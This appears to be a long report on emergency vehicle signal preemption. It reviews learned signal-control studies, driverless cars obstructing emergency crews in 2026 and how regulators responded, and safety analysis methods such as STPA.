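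Training cannot find the right weight, because the weight expresses how much the city values an ambulance's time. The reward also doesn't protect anyone it leaves out. If the software could skip six seconds of yellow and all-red, it would cut the ambulance's wait from eight seconds to two and gain 300 points at a weight of 50, even with a car still in the junction. The software must therefore be prevented from shortening the yellow and all-red periods to gain reward.

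A reward can also fail to encourage what its designers intended. The formula in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* gives one point for each metre the ambulance advances and ten for arriving, and subtracts 0.01 points for each queued car in every five-second step. Points earned late count as much as points earned early, so an 1,800-metre trip earns 1,800 points for progress whether it takes two minutes or ten. An ambulance at full speed earns 75 points a step, but a slower one earns the same total over more steps. With 100 cars queued, an extra minute on the road loses only 12 points. Subtracting a fixed amount for every second of the trip would penalise delay much more heavily.

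### EMVLight: one learner at each junction

EMVLight (first published by Su and colleagues in 2022 and extended in Su's dissertation) chooses the route and the signals together. It treats each junction as an agent, a separate learner that sets its own lights. With eight phases at each of 25 junctions, a single controller for the whole network would have to choose among about 4 × 10²² possible actions at every step.

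The junctions also share the routing. In a decentralised scheme of this kind, each junction can estimate the travel time from there to the destination and update it using its neighbours' estimates. Suppose the ambulance can leave a junction by a 20-second road to a neighbour 100 seconds from the patient, or by a 50-second road to one 80 seconds away. The first route takes 120 seconds and the second 130, so the junction recommends the first. If a queue increases the travel time on the first road to 35 seconds, that route takes 135 seconds and the junction recommends the second.

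Each agent learns by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the software, the actor, chooses the lights and another, the critic, predicts the resulting reward. When a choice turns out better than predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Su gives agents different rewards depending on where the ambulance is, so that those near it prioritize clearing its path and the others prioritize reducing general congestion.

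EMVLight's route also depends on whether other drivers have room to pull aside. Su estimates this from each road's width and the number of cars on it, and assumes that the ambulance can travel at full speed where an emergency lane can form. A slightly longer road may therefore be faster if it has spare width.

Su tested EMVLight on a synthetic grid of 25 junctions and on networks based on Hell's Kitchen in Manhattan (48 junctions) and part of Hangzhou, China (16 junctions). Some of the comparison methods combined a fixed or regularly updated route with max-pressure control, which gives green to the movements with the largest difference between the queues before and beyond the junction. EMVLight cut the emergency vehicle's travel time by up to 42.6% and the average travel time of all vehicles by up to 23.5%.

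The second figure is surprising because preemption normally slows other traffic. A likely explanation is that EMVLight manages signals across the whole network, including those far from the ambulance, so part of the gain may come from better everyday signal control. A city could get that part without linking its signals to ambulances. The simulated traffic also left plenty of room for improvement. In the Manhattan network, the average trip took 1,650 seconds (more than 27 minutes) even with no emergency vehicle present. Both percentages are the best results among several networks and settings, so they do not show what a city with well-timed preemption and lighter traffic would gain.

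Su evaluates EMVLight by travel times, which do not measure near misses or whether pedestrians have time to cross. Restricting each agent to a list of eight permitted phases prevents conflicting greens if the list is correct, but it does not protect someone still in the junction when the phase changes.

The dissertation also estimates that EMVLight could let ambulances reach more than 95% of New York City's residents within the benchmark response time. This estimate uses delays from nine junctions in the synthetic grid, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in New York, but it is a reason to test the system on a detailed model of the city.

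### Learning from recorded trips

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (March 2026), by Su and two colleagues, keeps the route fixed and learns only to control the signals. Its method, the Decision Transformer, uses the type of neural network behind most language models. It learns from a fixed set of recorded trips rather than by trial and error.

The team recorded 5,000 simulated trips and labelled each step with the total reward still to come on that trip. The network learned to predict the next light settings from this label and up to 30 recent steps. After training, an operator enters a target for the total reward, and the network chooses the settings that tended to accompany that total in the recordings. After each step, the software subtracts the reward earned from the target.

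The team presents training on recorded trips as safer than trial and error, which could endanger people on real streets, but the trial-and-error methods in the comparison also trained in a simulator, where nobody was at risk. A city would also find such recordings hard to collect, because the lights changed at random in 15% of the trips and a competent rule made frequent random errors in another 15%. When the team trained the network only on trips that followed the competent rule, the ambulance's average time rose from 88.6 to 118.5 seconds, which is worse than the rule's own 98.7 seconds. A city that recorded only its normal operations would probably have the same problem.

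The main test used a grid of 16 junctions, with these average results over 100 trips:

| Method | Ambulance's travel time (seconds) | Delay per other vehicle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-timing preemption | 142.3 | 12.4 |
| Max-pressure control | 118.7 | 11.9 |
| Greedy preemption | 98.7 | 18.6 |
| Best trial-and-error method | 95.2 | 13.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 88.6 | 11.3 |

The headline result, a 37.7% reduction, compares the Decision Transformer with fixed-timing preemption, which poorly represents a good conventional system because each signal reacts only when the ambulance is within 75 metres. At the simulator's top speed of 15 metres a second, this gives five seconds' notice, whereas a check-in point 1,000 feet away would give 20. Greedy preemption, which forces an immediate green for the ambulance at every junction, is a stronger baseline. The Decision Transformer beat it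 by only 10%, but reduced other drivers' delay by 39%. If the result holds up, the method mainly benefits other drivers.

The travel times are doubtful. The paper shows an ambulance travelling six 300-metre roads in 87 seconds, but at 15 metres a second, 1,800 metres takes at least 120 seconds. The paper also gives six roads as the average route length, which would make the average travel time of 88.6 seconds impossible. Its rule for choosing start and end points implies an average of about three roads, so the average time could be right and the stated route length wrong, but that would not explain the 87-second trip.

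On larger grids, the team gave each junction its own agent and let neighbouring agents share information. With 64 junctions, the ambulance took 226.3 seconds when the agents communicated and 258.1 seconds when they did not. With 16 junctions, communication made almost no difference. This supports Su's case for coordination on long routes, though both results come from the same simulator and have the same uncertainty about travel times.

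### What the urgency dial does

The operator can make ambulance trips faster or slower with a single trained network by changing the target reward. The team tried seven targets. The last column below shows how much longer each of the other drivers is delayed for every second the ambulance saves, compared with the row above.

| Target reward | Ambulance's travel time (seconds) | Delay per other vehicle (seconds) | Extra delay per ambulance second saved |
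|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 138.2 | 5.4 | – |
| −200 | 124.5 | 6.7 | 0.09 |
| −100 | 108.7 | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| −50 | 96.3 | 9.8 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.3 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 78.1 | 14.3 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 72.4 | 16.8 | 0.44 |

As the target speed rises, each second saved for the ambulance delays other drivers more. If the trip affects 100 other drivers, each second saved adds about nine seconds to their combined delay at the slow end and 44 at the fast end. Choosing a target of 100 over 50 therefore implies a weight of at least 44 in the simple reward above.

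It is less clear why changing the target reward works. The best total reward in the recordings was −198, so five of the seven targets are higher than the reward for any trip in the network's training data. The team suggests that the network combines good decisions from different trips. That is possible, but it means the most useful settings depend on extrapolation.

The reward also subtracts points for queues, so a low target means a worse trip overall rather than a slower ambulance in exchange for less delay to everyone else. Recorded trips with higher totals tended to have shorter queues, yet in the test the lowest target produced the least delay for other drivers. The recorded totals also don't fit the published formula. With the typical queue penalties the paper gives, every completed trip should have earned a positive total, but they run from −1,487 to −198. The experiments may have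 used a different reward from the published one, which would make it hard to predict what changing the target would do in other settings.

A second version adds a separate budget for queues. With the tightest budget, the ambulance took 82 to 86 seconds and other drivers lost 5.2 to 5.8 seconds each. With the loosest, the ambulance took 85 to 94 seconds and other drivers lost 8.4 to 14.2 seconds each. The tightest budget was at least as good for nearly everyone, so these results give a dispatcher no reason to loosen it. However, it allows no queued cars, which is impossible on a busy road, so it works as guidance to limit disruption to other traffic rather than as a strict limit. The team calls this test preliminary and did not check how often trips stayed within the budget.

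### Who should hold the dial

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* proposes setting the dial by the priority codes that dispatchers already use, with a target of 100 for a cardiac arrest and −200 for non-emergency transport. But on about 2% of trips at 100, and 8% at 150, the lights switched back and forth without helping the ambulance or other traffic. The proposal would give cardiac arrest patients the least reliable of the seven settings, so a lower maximum would be wiser. Non-emergency transport arguably should not get preemption at all.

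A dispatcher knows the most about the call but doesn't see the delay on side streets, and has every reason to raise the emergency vehicle's priority. A traffic engineer sees that delay but doesn't know the patient's condition. Neither can tell from a priority setting like −50 how many seconds anyone will gain or lose.

The delay to other drivers is also uneven. With the dial at zero, drivers at junctions along the ambulance's route lost 8 to 10 seconds on average, while those on crossing streets beside it lost 14 to 16. Under fixed-timing preemption, the average at each junction was between 11 and 14 seconds. Near a hospital or fire station, the same streets would bear the extra delay day after day, so their residents have a legitimate interest in how the dial is set.

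The city should therefore choose the settings in advance and publish them as expected seconds gained and lost for each grade of call. Dispatch software can apply the setting for the grade, and crews can change it by regrading the call when they learn more about the patient. People who know about the call then make the medical judgement, while officials who answer to all road users decide the trade-off between seconds gained and lost.

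### VLMLight: cameras and language models

Most learned controllers receive traffic data as numbers such as queue lengths, which do not show whether a queued vehicle is an ambulance. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *VLMLight* with cameras and language models. A vision-language model describes the view from each approach to the intersection, and a language model uses the descriptions to classify the situation as routine or not. If it is routine, an ordinary learned controller sets the lights.

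If the descriptions mention an emergency vehicle, three more language-model steps follow. The first matches the descriptions to the signal phases, the second picks a phase, and the third checks the choice. The team calls this last step rule verification, but it checks only that the phase is on the list of available ones. Ordinary code then repeats the check. If the choice still fails after several attempts, the system falls back on the learned controller, which doesn't account for the emergency vehicle. Using the language model for this check adds half a second to the decision and little safety, since a single line of code can check a list instantly.

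The team tested the system in simulations of three junctions, in South Korea, Hong Kong and France. At the Korean junction, emergency vehicles waited an average of 7.5 seconds, 66% less than the 22.0 seconds under the best learned controller without the language models. Their total travel time fell by only 28%, from 69.7 to 49.9 seconds. The team writes that both measures fell by over 60% at all three junctions, but the paper's results do not support this.

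It also claims that other traffic slowed by less than 1%. That is true in Korea, but in Hong Kong and France average travel times were about 5% longer than under the best learned controller.

VLMLight was not compared with a conventional preemption system. Most of the systems it was compared with, including fixed timings, max-pressure control and five learned controllers, were not designed to favour emergency vehicles. One did take them into account, with a language model choosing the lights directly from the vision model's descriptions. At the Korean junction, emergency vehicles waited about 11 seconds under that simpler version, though it slowed other traffic much more than VLMLight did. This suggests that most of the reduction in waiting comes from recognising the vehicle, which a roof-mounted emitter also achieves. The sample was also small. The half-hour recordings contained 22 emergency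 vehicles in Korea, 17 in Hong Kong and 7 in France, and the team used only the last ten minutes of each for testing.

Slow decisions are a more serious problem. The full decision took 11.5 seconds at the Korean junction and about 9.4 at the others, on a computer with five high-end graphics processors. At the simulation's speed limit of 13.9 metres a second, an ambulance covers 160 metres in 11.5 seconds. With another six seconds for the yellow and all-red, the cameras would have to recognise the ambulance from at least 240 metres or so away for it to get a green without slowing. Wang and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because it fits within the 13 seconds of minimum green and yellow. The decision can therefore be ready for the next change of lights, but the ambulance may still have to wait.

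Newer models may well be faster, but they would still need to recognize emergency vehicles accurately. When the team replaced the vision model with a smaller one from the same family, emergency vehicles' travel time at the Korean junction rose from 49.9 to 76.1 seconds, longer than under the controller that ignored them. The team thinks the smaller model missed some emergency vehicles and mistook ordinary vehicles for them. Where emergency vehicles already send authenticated requests, those requests identify them to the signal more quickly and reliably than a vision model does.

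### A language model that adjusts an ordinary controller

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, argue that language models are too slow and too prone to inventing facts to control traffic lights directly. In their system, a language model reads a short description of an incident and adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, which still chooses the signal phases.

With max-pressure control, the language model changes the weight given to each lane. Suppose the east–west queues exceed those beyond the junction by ten cars, and the north–south queues by four. With equal weights, the east–west road gets the green. If an ambulance is approaching from the north and the model triples the weight on the north–south road, that road's score rises from 4 to 12 and it gets the green instead. But the weight only multiplies the difference between the queues before and beyond the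 junction. If those queues were equal, the score would be zero whatever the weight, so an ambulance on that road might get no help. A preemption request does not depend on this difference.

The model can also consult a database of past incidents. Wei and colleagues supplied three crashes and three cases of roadworks, so that an ambulance would be new to the system. After each decision, a second language-model step evaluates the result and adds it to the database.

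One simulation had ten ambulances in an hour at a single junction. In its most striking result, with more traffic than the junction could handle, adding ambulance priority to a max-pressure controller cut the ambulances' average delay from 97.6 seconds to zero. The baseline had no ambulance priority at all, so conventional preemption might have removed much of that delay too.

The system did not always respond well at first. In one example, with a controller that plans ahead by predicting traffic, the language model failed to find the best settings for the first ambulance but succeeded the second time by using stored feedback. A simpler version, without instructions to reason step by step, chose the wrong lanes and in some cases slightly increased the ambulance's delay. On a real road, an initial failure to find the best settings would delay a patient's care. A city could rehearse ambulance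 calls in simulation beforehand, but it would then have to stop the database from changing so that the deployed system stayed the same as the one it had tested.

Wei and colleagues ran a separate test with elderly pedestrians who walk at 0.7 metres a second. In one setting, 84.5% finished crossing during the green the first time the system encountered them, and 98.7% did the second time. Even then, more than 1% were still in the road when the green ended. A fixed rule or a pedestrian detector is a better way to set crossing time than a model that learns by trial and error.

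### Signal rules in the simulations

The three most recent studies all limit the software to phases whose movements do not conflict. They differ in how much other behaviour of real signals they include.

| Study | Change between phases | Shortest green | Pedestrians in the ambulance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* | Instant, with no yellow or all-red | Software can change the phase every 5 seconds | None |
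| Wang and colleagues | 3-second yellow | 10 seconds | None |
| Wei and colleagues | 3-second yellow | 15 seconds | None |

These omissions affect the results as well as safety. If changing the lights takes six seconds and the software picks a different phase every five seconds, the junction never shows a green. Even with a three-second yellow, each change delays traffic about three seconds less than a full yellow and all-red would on a typical 30-mile-an-hour road. Software trained under these conditions will learn to change the lights too often. Leaving out pedestrians hides a longer delay, because the signal may have to wait for someone to finish crossing.

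A real controller could impose the missing yellow, all-red and pedestrian intervals. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* proposes sending the network's choices as recommendations that the local controller can override, with the controller returning to its normal plan if the software fails. This would protect people at the junction, but the lights would respond more slowly than they did in training. The training simulator therefore needs to use the same interval lengths as the street.

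Roy and colleagues avoided most of this mismatch by letting their model choose only when to send a request. Software that also plans the route could work within the same limit, sending requests further ahead and leaving every light change to the controller. But it could not then retime the surrounding signals, which may provide much of the benefit to other drivers. A city that wants that benefit has to give the software more control, and so has more to test before using it on the road.

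## Getting other traffic out of the way, including driverless cars

A green light helps an ambulance only if the cars in front of it move. Their drivers have to notice the ambulance, work out where it is coming from and find somewhere to pull over. Driverless cars have to do the same, and in 2026 the US road safety regulator and the state of California both intervened because some were failing to do so.

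### How drivers respond to a siren

American traffic laws generally require drivers to move to the right-hand edge of the road and stop until the emergency vehicle has passed. This works well on a road with a wide shoulder. But at a red light, the driver at the front of the queue can't get out of the way without entering the junction, and the drivers behind may have no room to move. Preemption helps by letting the whole queue drive forward.

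The rule to stop can undo that benefit. If the first driver hears the siren just as the light turns green and stays put, nobody behind can move. It is better to drive through the junction and pull over on the far side. If a request allows just enough time for a queue to clear, a first driver who hesitates for ten seconds delays the fire engine by about ten seconds.

Sirens are also hard to locate from inside a closed car with music playing, so a driver may know an ambulance is near but not which way to move. Some drivers brake abruptly, and others swing left into the gap the crew was about to use. Drivers who have let one fire engine past may pull out in front of a second.

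*Distributed Real-Time Vehicle Control for Emergency Vehicle Transit* (2026) treats this uncertainty as a weakness of both route planning and signal control, since neither directs the other vehicles on the road. It proposes planning the movements of the emergency vehicle and the surrounding traffic together, and considers a scenario with 436 other vehicles on three long stretches of road. This approach requires vehicles to follow instructions, and in ordinary traffic one driver who ignores the plan could close the gap the others had opened.

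### Warnings inside the car

Digital alerts are a more modest step because they inform drivers without controlling their cars. When a crew turns on its emergency lights, a unit in the emergency vehicle sends the vehicle's position to a cloud service, which warns nearby drivers through the dashboard or a navigation app. The alert can reach drivers who have not heard the siren and can include the direction the emergency vehicle is coming from.

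Suppose an ambulance travelling at 40 miles an hour is catching up with a car travelling at 25. If the driver notices the siren when the ambulance is 60 metres behind, the driver has about nine seconds to move over. An alert at 300 metres gives 45 seconds, in which the car covers half a kilometre, so the driver can choose a good place to stop. If alerts come much earlier than that, the ambulance may turn off before it reaches the drivers, and those who pull over for nothing may ignore the next alert.

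How well alerts work also depends on how many cars can receive them. If one car in four is equipped, about nine in ten queues of eight cars will contain at least one equipped car, but only one queue in four will have one at the front, where it matters most. Position errors may also send a driver on a parallel road a warning meant for someone else.

The case for alerts rests mainly on this kind of arithmetic, not on measured reductions in response times. A city could measure the effect by switching the alerts on in alternate weeks and recording how far away an ambulance is when cars move out of its lane.

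### A driverless taxi and a fire engine in 2023

So far, driverless cars have often been harder to clear than cars with human drivers, who respond to a shout or a wave. Driverless cars should be the easiest traffic to clear, since one message can reach a whole fleet.

On 17 August 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine answering a call. The taxi's passenger went to hospital. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the taxi, said that buildings had hidden the engine until late, and that its path was harder to predict because it was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and the company agreed.

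Preemption might have prevented the crash, because a red light should stop a driverless taxi whether or not its software recognises a fire engine.

The DMV's better-known action against Cruise, two months later, had a different cause. According to InsideEVs, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her. The DMV also said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

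### The blocked ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others outside a bar in Austin, Texas. A video showed a driverless Waymo car blocking the street as paramedics tried to reach the scene. The ambulance driver had to find another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer got into the car within 90 seconds of arriving and drove it into a nearby parking garage.

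Captain Christa Stedman of Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services said the crews had prepared for such a situation and resolved it "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". Her service treated the victims, so its judgement deserves more weight than the video. But that judgement applies only to that night, when the ambulance had another way through and a trained officer was nearby. On a street with no detour, the same car might have held up the ambulance for two minutes. If the link in the Japanese cardiac arrest registry is causal, that delay would cut a cardiac arrest patient's odds of a good outcome by about a fifth.

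Austin's preparation helped. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transport safety group, told the Tribune that four years earlier the police had no system for getting into a driverless car and moving it. Officials in Dallas, where Waymo had begun operating the week before the shooting, were still working out their procedures.

Austin had recorded 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including collisions, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions. That total can't be converted into a rate without the number of miles driven. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin could train its crews but not set conditions for the companies. A state rule due to start at the end of May 2026 requires operators to get authorisation and provide a plan for how emergency crews should deal with their cars.

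### The federal regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) said it had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services over several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases".

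The letter names no companies and gives no count of incidents, so it doesn't show how often interference happens. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo. In June, an officer moved another Waymo blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. Shepardson, in *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, adds a late-May case from Dallas, where local media reported that a Waymo had partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

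The agency's letter told developers to give the problem priority and said that the agency would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It set no deadline for a fix, although TNW's headline says that companies had to fix the problem by the end of July. The letter also set no penalty, but it said that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns.

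Waymo did not immediately respond to Shepardson's request for comment. After the Austin shooting, it had told the Tribune that it appreciated first responders and was committed to "continuous learning", but did not explain what it would change.

For the longer term, NHTSA had also begun drafting performance standards for driverless cars and its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter. US law requires such standards to be objective, so a rule that cars must "yield to emergency vehicles" would need a repeatable test. For example, the test could require a car to leave the lane within a set number of seconds when a siren of a set loudness approaches from a set distance.

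### What prompted California's freeway order

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November 2026. Shortly before, a widely shared video had shown a Waymo trying to pass two California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them.

Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, links the order to the video, but the DMV notice that Barmann quotes gives the reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the incursions were into active construction zones with workers and equipment present, and that the traffic break also contributed to the order.

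Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that federal records listed 13 earlier cases of Waymo cars entering closed construction areas on highways, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway service on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It returned to the freeways in late July and early August with updated software. In early November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to 5 November and the traffic break to the next day, while KQED places both in the following week.

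According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", a description that is hard to reconcile with 13 earlier cases and a recall.

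The company also claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, it doesn't address the complaint, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance can do harm without hitting anything.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the state's rules on deploying driverless cars, allows the department to restrict a company's permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

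### Recognising an emergency and responding to it

The most direct remedy is for the car itself to recognise an emergency vehicle. The two-microphone siren detector described earlier worked at up to 50 metres. At that distance, an ambulance closing at 15 miles an hour would reach the car in about seven seconds, which may be enough time to pull over on a wide road but not to get out of a narrow street.

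Light and siren detection also misses some of what police do. During a traffic break, drivers have to infer from how the police cars move that they should stay back. Barmann asks whether Waymo's software recognises police without flashing lights. The video alone isn't enough to tell, but a test that used only lights and sirens would not reveal such a problem.

The car then has to choose the right response. Stopping is the natural fallback when the software cannot determine what to do, and it is usually safe for the passengers, but it blocks the ambulance if only one lane is open. California requires manufacturers to describe how a failing car would stop safely, including how it would move clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable". Designers should apply the same principle when a working car cannot determine how to respond, and test whether it leaves a usable lane.

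### Orders, remote staff and manual takeover

Recognition will sometimes fail, so emergency services also need a way to direct the cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's new rules on 28 April. Some took effect at once and others later. From 1 July 2026, the official text requires manufacturers of driverless cars weighing up to 10,000 pounds to certify that they meet these conditions:

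| What the company must provide | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A telephone line for emergency officials, answered by remote staff who know the car's situation | 30 seconds |
| A two-way voice link for officials near the car | 30 seconds to reach remote staff |
| An instruction to the fleet to leave or avoid an area, after an emergency official's message | 2 minutes |
| The information an official needs to start sending such messages | 30 business days after the official gives notice |
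| Remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as directed | None stated |

The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars. The cars then have to drive out of the area, perhaps through the same congestion that is delaying the emergency services. A keep-out order therefore suits a fire or a shooting, where the scene may stay active for hours. It is much less useful for clearing the road ahead of a fire engine, which travels a mile in two minutes at 30 miles an hour.

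Routing software could prepare the message as soon as the dispatcher sends the engine. If the trip takes six minutes, cars on the last few streets of the route would have time to leave. The software would need to limit the message to a small area, because a fleet leaving a whole district at once could meet the engine on its way in.

The emergency official also decides how long an area stays closed, including any extension. The California DMV put this in the final text after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the state law on these messages. Companies whose cars enter a closed area may face restrictions or suspension. Police can also issue a notice to a company when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

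Manual takeover worked in Austin because the car had a steering wheel and an officer knew what to do. California's press release lists access to manual override systems as a new requirement, but the official text requires access only if a car has such a system. In that case, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the car, and the company must train them. The distinction will matter more if companies deploy cars without steering wheels or pedals, which proposed federal changes would make easier, according to TNW. An officer cannot drive such a car into a parking garage unless the manufacturer provides some other control.

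The requirement for remote staff has a similar gap. The rule lists their three powers with "or" between them, so a company might argue that staff only need to be able to immobilise the car. That would protect firefighters working around it but would not clear the lane. A city negotiating with an operator should ask that remote staff be able to move the car within a set time.

Remote staff can also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary federal report that the Tribune describes. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated the industry's remote operations and found that companies differed in where these staff worked, their qualifications and how much connection delay they accepted. Any of these differences could affect how quickly an ambulance gets past. Markey asked NHTSA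 to open its own investigation.

Remote help also needs a working connection. California requires companies to use a redundant communications network and to monitor the link continuously. The connection matters most in a large emergency, when many cars may need help at once. According to Paoletto, Waymos have stopped at junctions during a power cut, which can also disable traffic signals.

### What a routing system should do about a blocked lane

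A routing system has to treat a road blocked by a stationary driverless car as closed until someone moves the car. If a crew takes 30 seconds to reach remote staff and the car takes another minute to move, a detour that adds less than 90 seconds is faster. The software should offer that detour without waiting for the call to fail. If the crew takes it, the system should cancel its requests along the old route.

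The company operating a driverless car usually knows that the car has stopped before an ambulance reaches it. California collects reports of immobilised cars, but reports filed later come too late to help a crew on the road. If dispatch centres received a live feed of stopped cars, routing software could send ambulances around the blocked street. The feed would need to include cars that had stopped because their software could not work out what to do, and the dispatch centre could not assume that a road was clear just because no car had reported stopping there.

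### Automating the emergency vehicle itself

Another approach is to automate the emergency vehicle itself. Park, So and colleagues (2020) simulated this in combination with signal preemption in *Automated Emergency Vehicle Control Strategy Based on Automated Driving Controls*. Software controlled the vehicle's speed and following distance and decided when to change lanes. The idea is that a vehicle that picks its gaps well depends less on other drivers getting out of its way.

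The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study in Munich Found Emergency Vehicles Experienced 15 to 51 Percent* (2025) summarises a simulation of a 4.18-kilometre section of the Frankfurter Ring in Munich with three signalised junctions. The 18 scenarios varied in driving aggressiveness and in when preemption began. In the base scenario, the emergency vehicle was involved in 8.9 traffic conflicts, meaning encounters that could have led to a collision. With automated control, the figure fell to between 4.4 and 7.6, a reduction of 15% to 51%. The emergency vehicle also had up to 35.2% less delay than normal traffic.

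The delay figure compares the emergency vehicle with ordinary cars, so it doesn't show how much time automation would save over a trained human driver using the same green lights. Park and colleagues conclude that automated driving and preemption are most effective when used together.

The safety result is promising but has a narrow basis. The wide range shows how much the result depends on the settings, and the best setting on this road might not be the best on another. A conflict in a simulation is only a proxy for a crash. Simulated drivers follow equations that normally keep them from colliding, whereas real drivers sometimes panic, freeze or swerve the wrong way when they hear a siren. The study covered only three junctions on one road, so it offers little guidance on narrow streets, where the software may have no gap to find.

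The incidents of 2026 are another reason for caution. An automated ambulance would have to deal with construction zones, police directions and blocked lanes, which driverless taxis have handled poorly, and it would do so at higher speed with a patient on board. In the near term, it would be more practical to use the Munich work to advise a human driver on speed and lane choice, although the study did not test that and drivers might not follow the advice.

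## Finding what can fail and deciding what happens then

Miovision, the vendor, assessed the risks of Detroit's cloud preemption pilot in April 2026, a month before the city permitted it. Its *Risk Assessment to Pilot Opticom Cloud EVP Platform for Detroit Fire Department* (2026) covers four risks and scores each by multiplying its likelihood by its impact.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Remedy |
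|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication or cloud outage | 2 | 1 | 2 | Signals keep to normal timing |
| Stuck request | 2 | 1 | 2 | Requests expire after a set time |
| Conflicting requests | 3 | 1 | 3 | First come, first served, and priority tiers |
| Missing timing plans | 4 | 1 | 4 | The city supplies the plans |

All four impacts have the lowest rating, "negligible". On a five-by-five scale, a risk with that rating cannot score more than 5 out of 25, even if it is certain to happen. A footnote gives the range of scores as 7 to 25, but all four scores fall below it. A City of Detroit (2025) assessment of four roadside units rates the falling hazard during installation as "major" but rare. That also scores 4, so multiplying the two ratings gives a rare serious injury the same score as a frequent nuisance.

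The remedies are sensible, but "negligible" is hard to defend. *Employ Emergency Vehicle Preemption*, an American road safety brochure, warns that drivers held too long at a preempted signal may run the red light, so a stuck request could cause a crash. Miovision also lists two rules for conflicting requests without explaining how they combine, although they can rank the same two vehicles in opposite orders.

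The list leaves out pedestrians, wrong vehicle positions and requests that end too early. It also omits forged requests, although the introduction mentions that the service authenticates each request. A short list may be all the city asked for. City of Detroit's *Detroit Fire Department EVP Pilot* (2026) describes a 90-day trial in one neighbourhood, and the existing controllers still change the lights. But readers can't tell what is missing from a list of whatever people happened to think of.

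### Asking how a command can do harm

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a more systematic method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. This works for a relay that wears out, but less well for software, which can do exactly what its programmers intended and still cause harm in a situation they did not foresee.

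A system can fail even when all its parts work as designed. A rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars were carried on ferries in Washington State, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. Signal preemption can fail in the same way. A small position error can turn the light green on a parallel road while every device works within its specification.

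STPA has four steps. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. For preemption, the crew or dispatcher starts a request, the preemption software passes it on, and the controller sets the lights. Vehicle positions, detector counts and the state of the signal come back. The third step takes each command in the diagram and asks when it could do harm:

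- if the controller does not give it;
- if the controller does give it;
- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

The fourth step is to look for causes. The checklist in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes late or missing feedback, a mistaken understanding of the situation, conflicting commands and broken components.

Leveson and Thomas insist that engineers list a harmful command even when a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail. By that rule, engineers should test what happens when a priority request gets stuck, rather than assume that its expiry time makes the impact negligible.

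They also report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They teach and promote the method and give no figures, so the claim deserves some caution. STPA also does not estimate how likely each problem is, so a city still has to decide which ones to fix first.

### The hazards of holding a green

The most important command in preemption is "hold green", which keeps the light green for the emergency vehicle's approach. The table applies the four questions to this command, using illustrative time limits.

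| Hazard | Possible cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given: the fire engine meets a red light without warning | The cloud link is down, or the junction has no preemption plan | Normal timing continues, and the crew gets a warning | Disconnect the link before the engine sets off |
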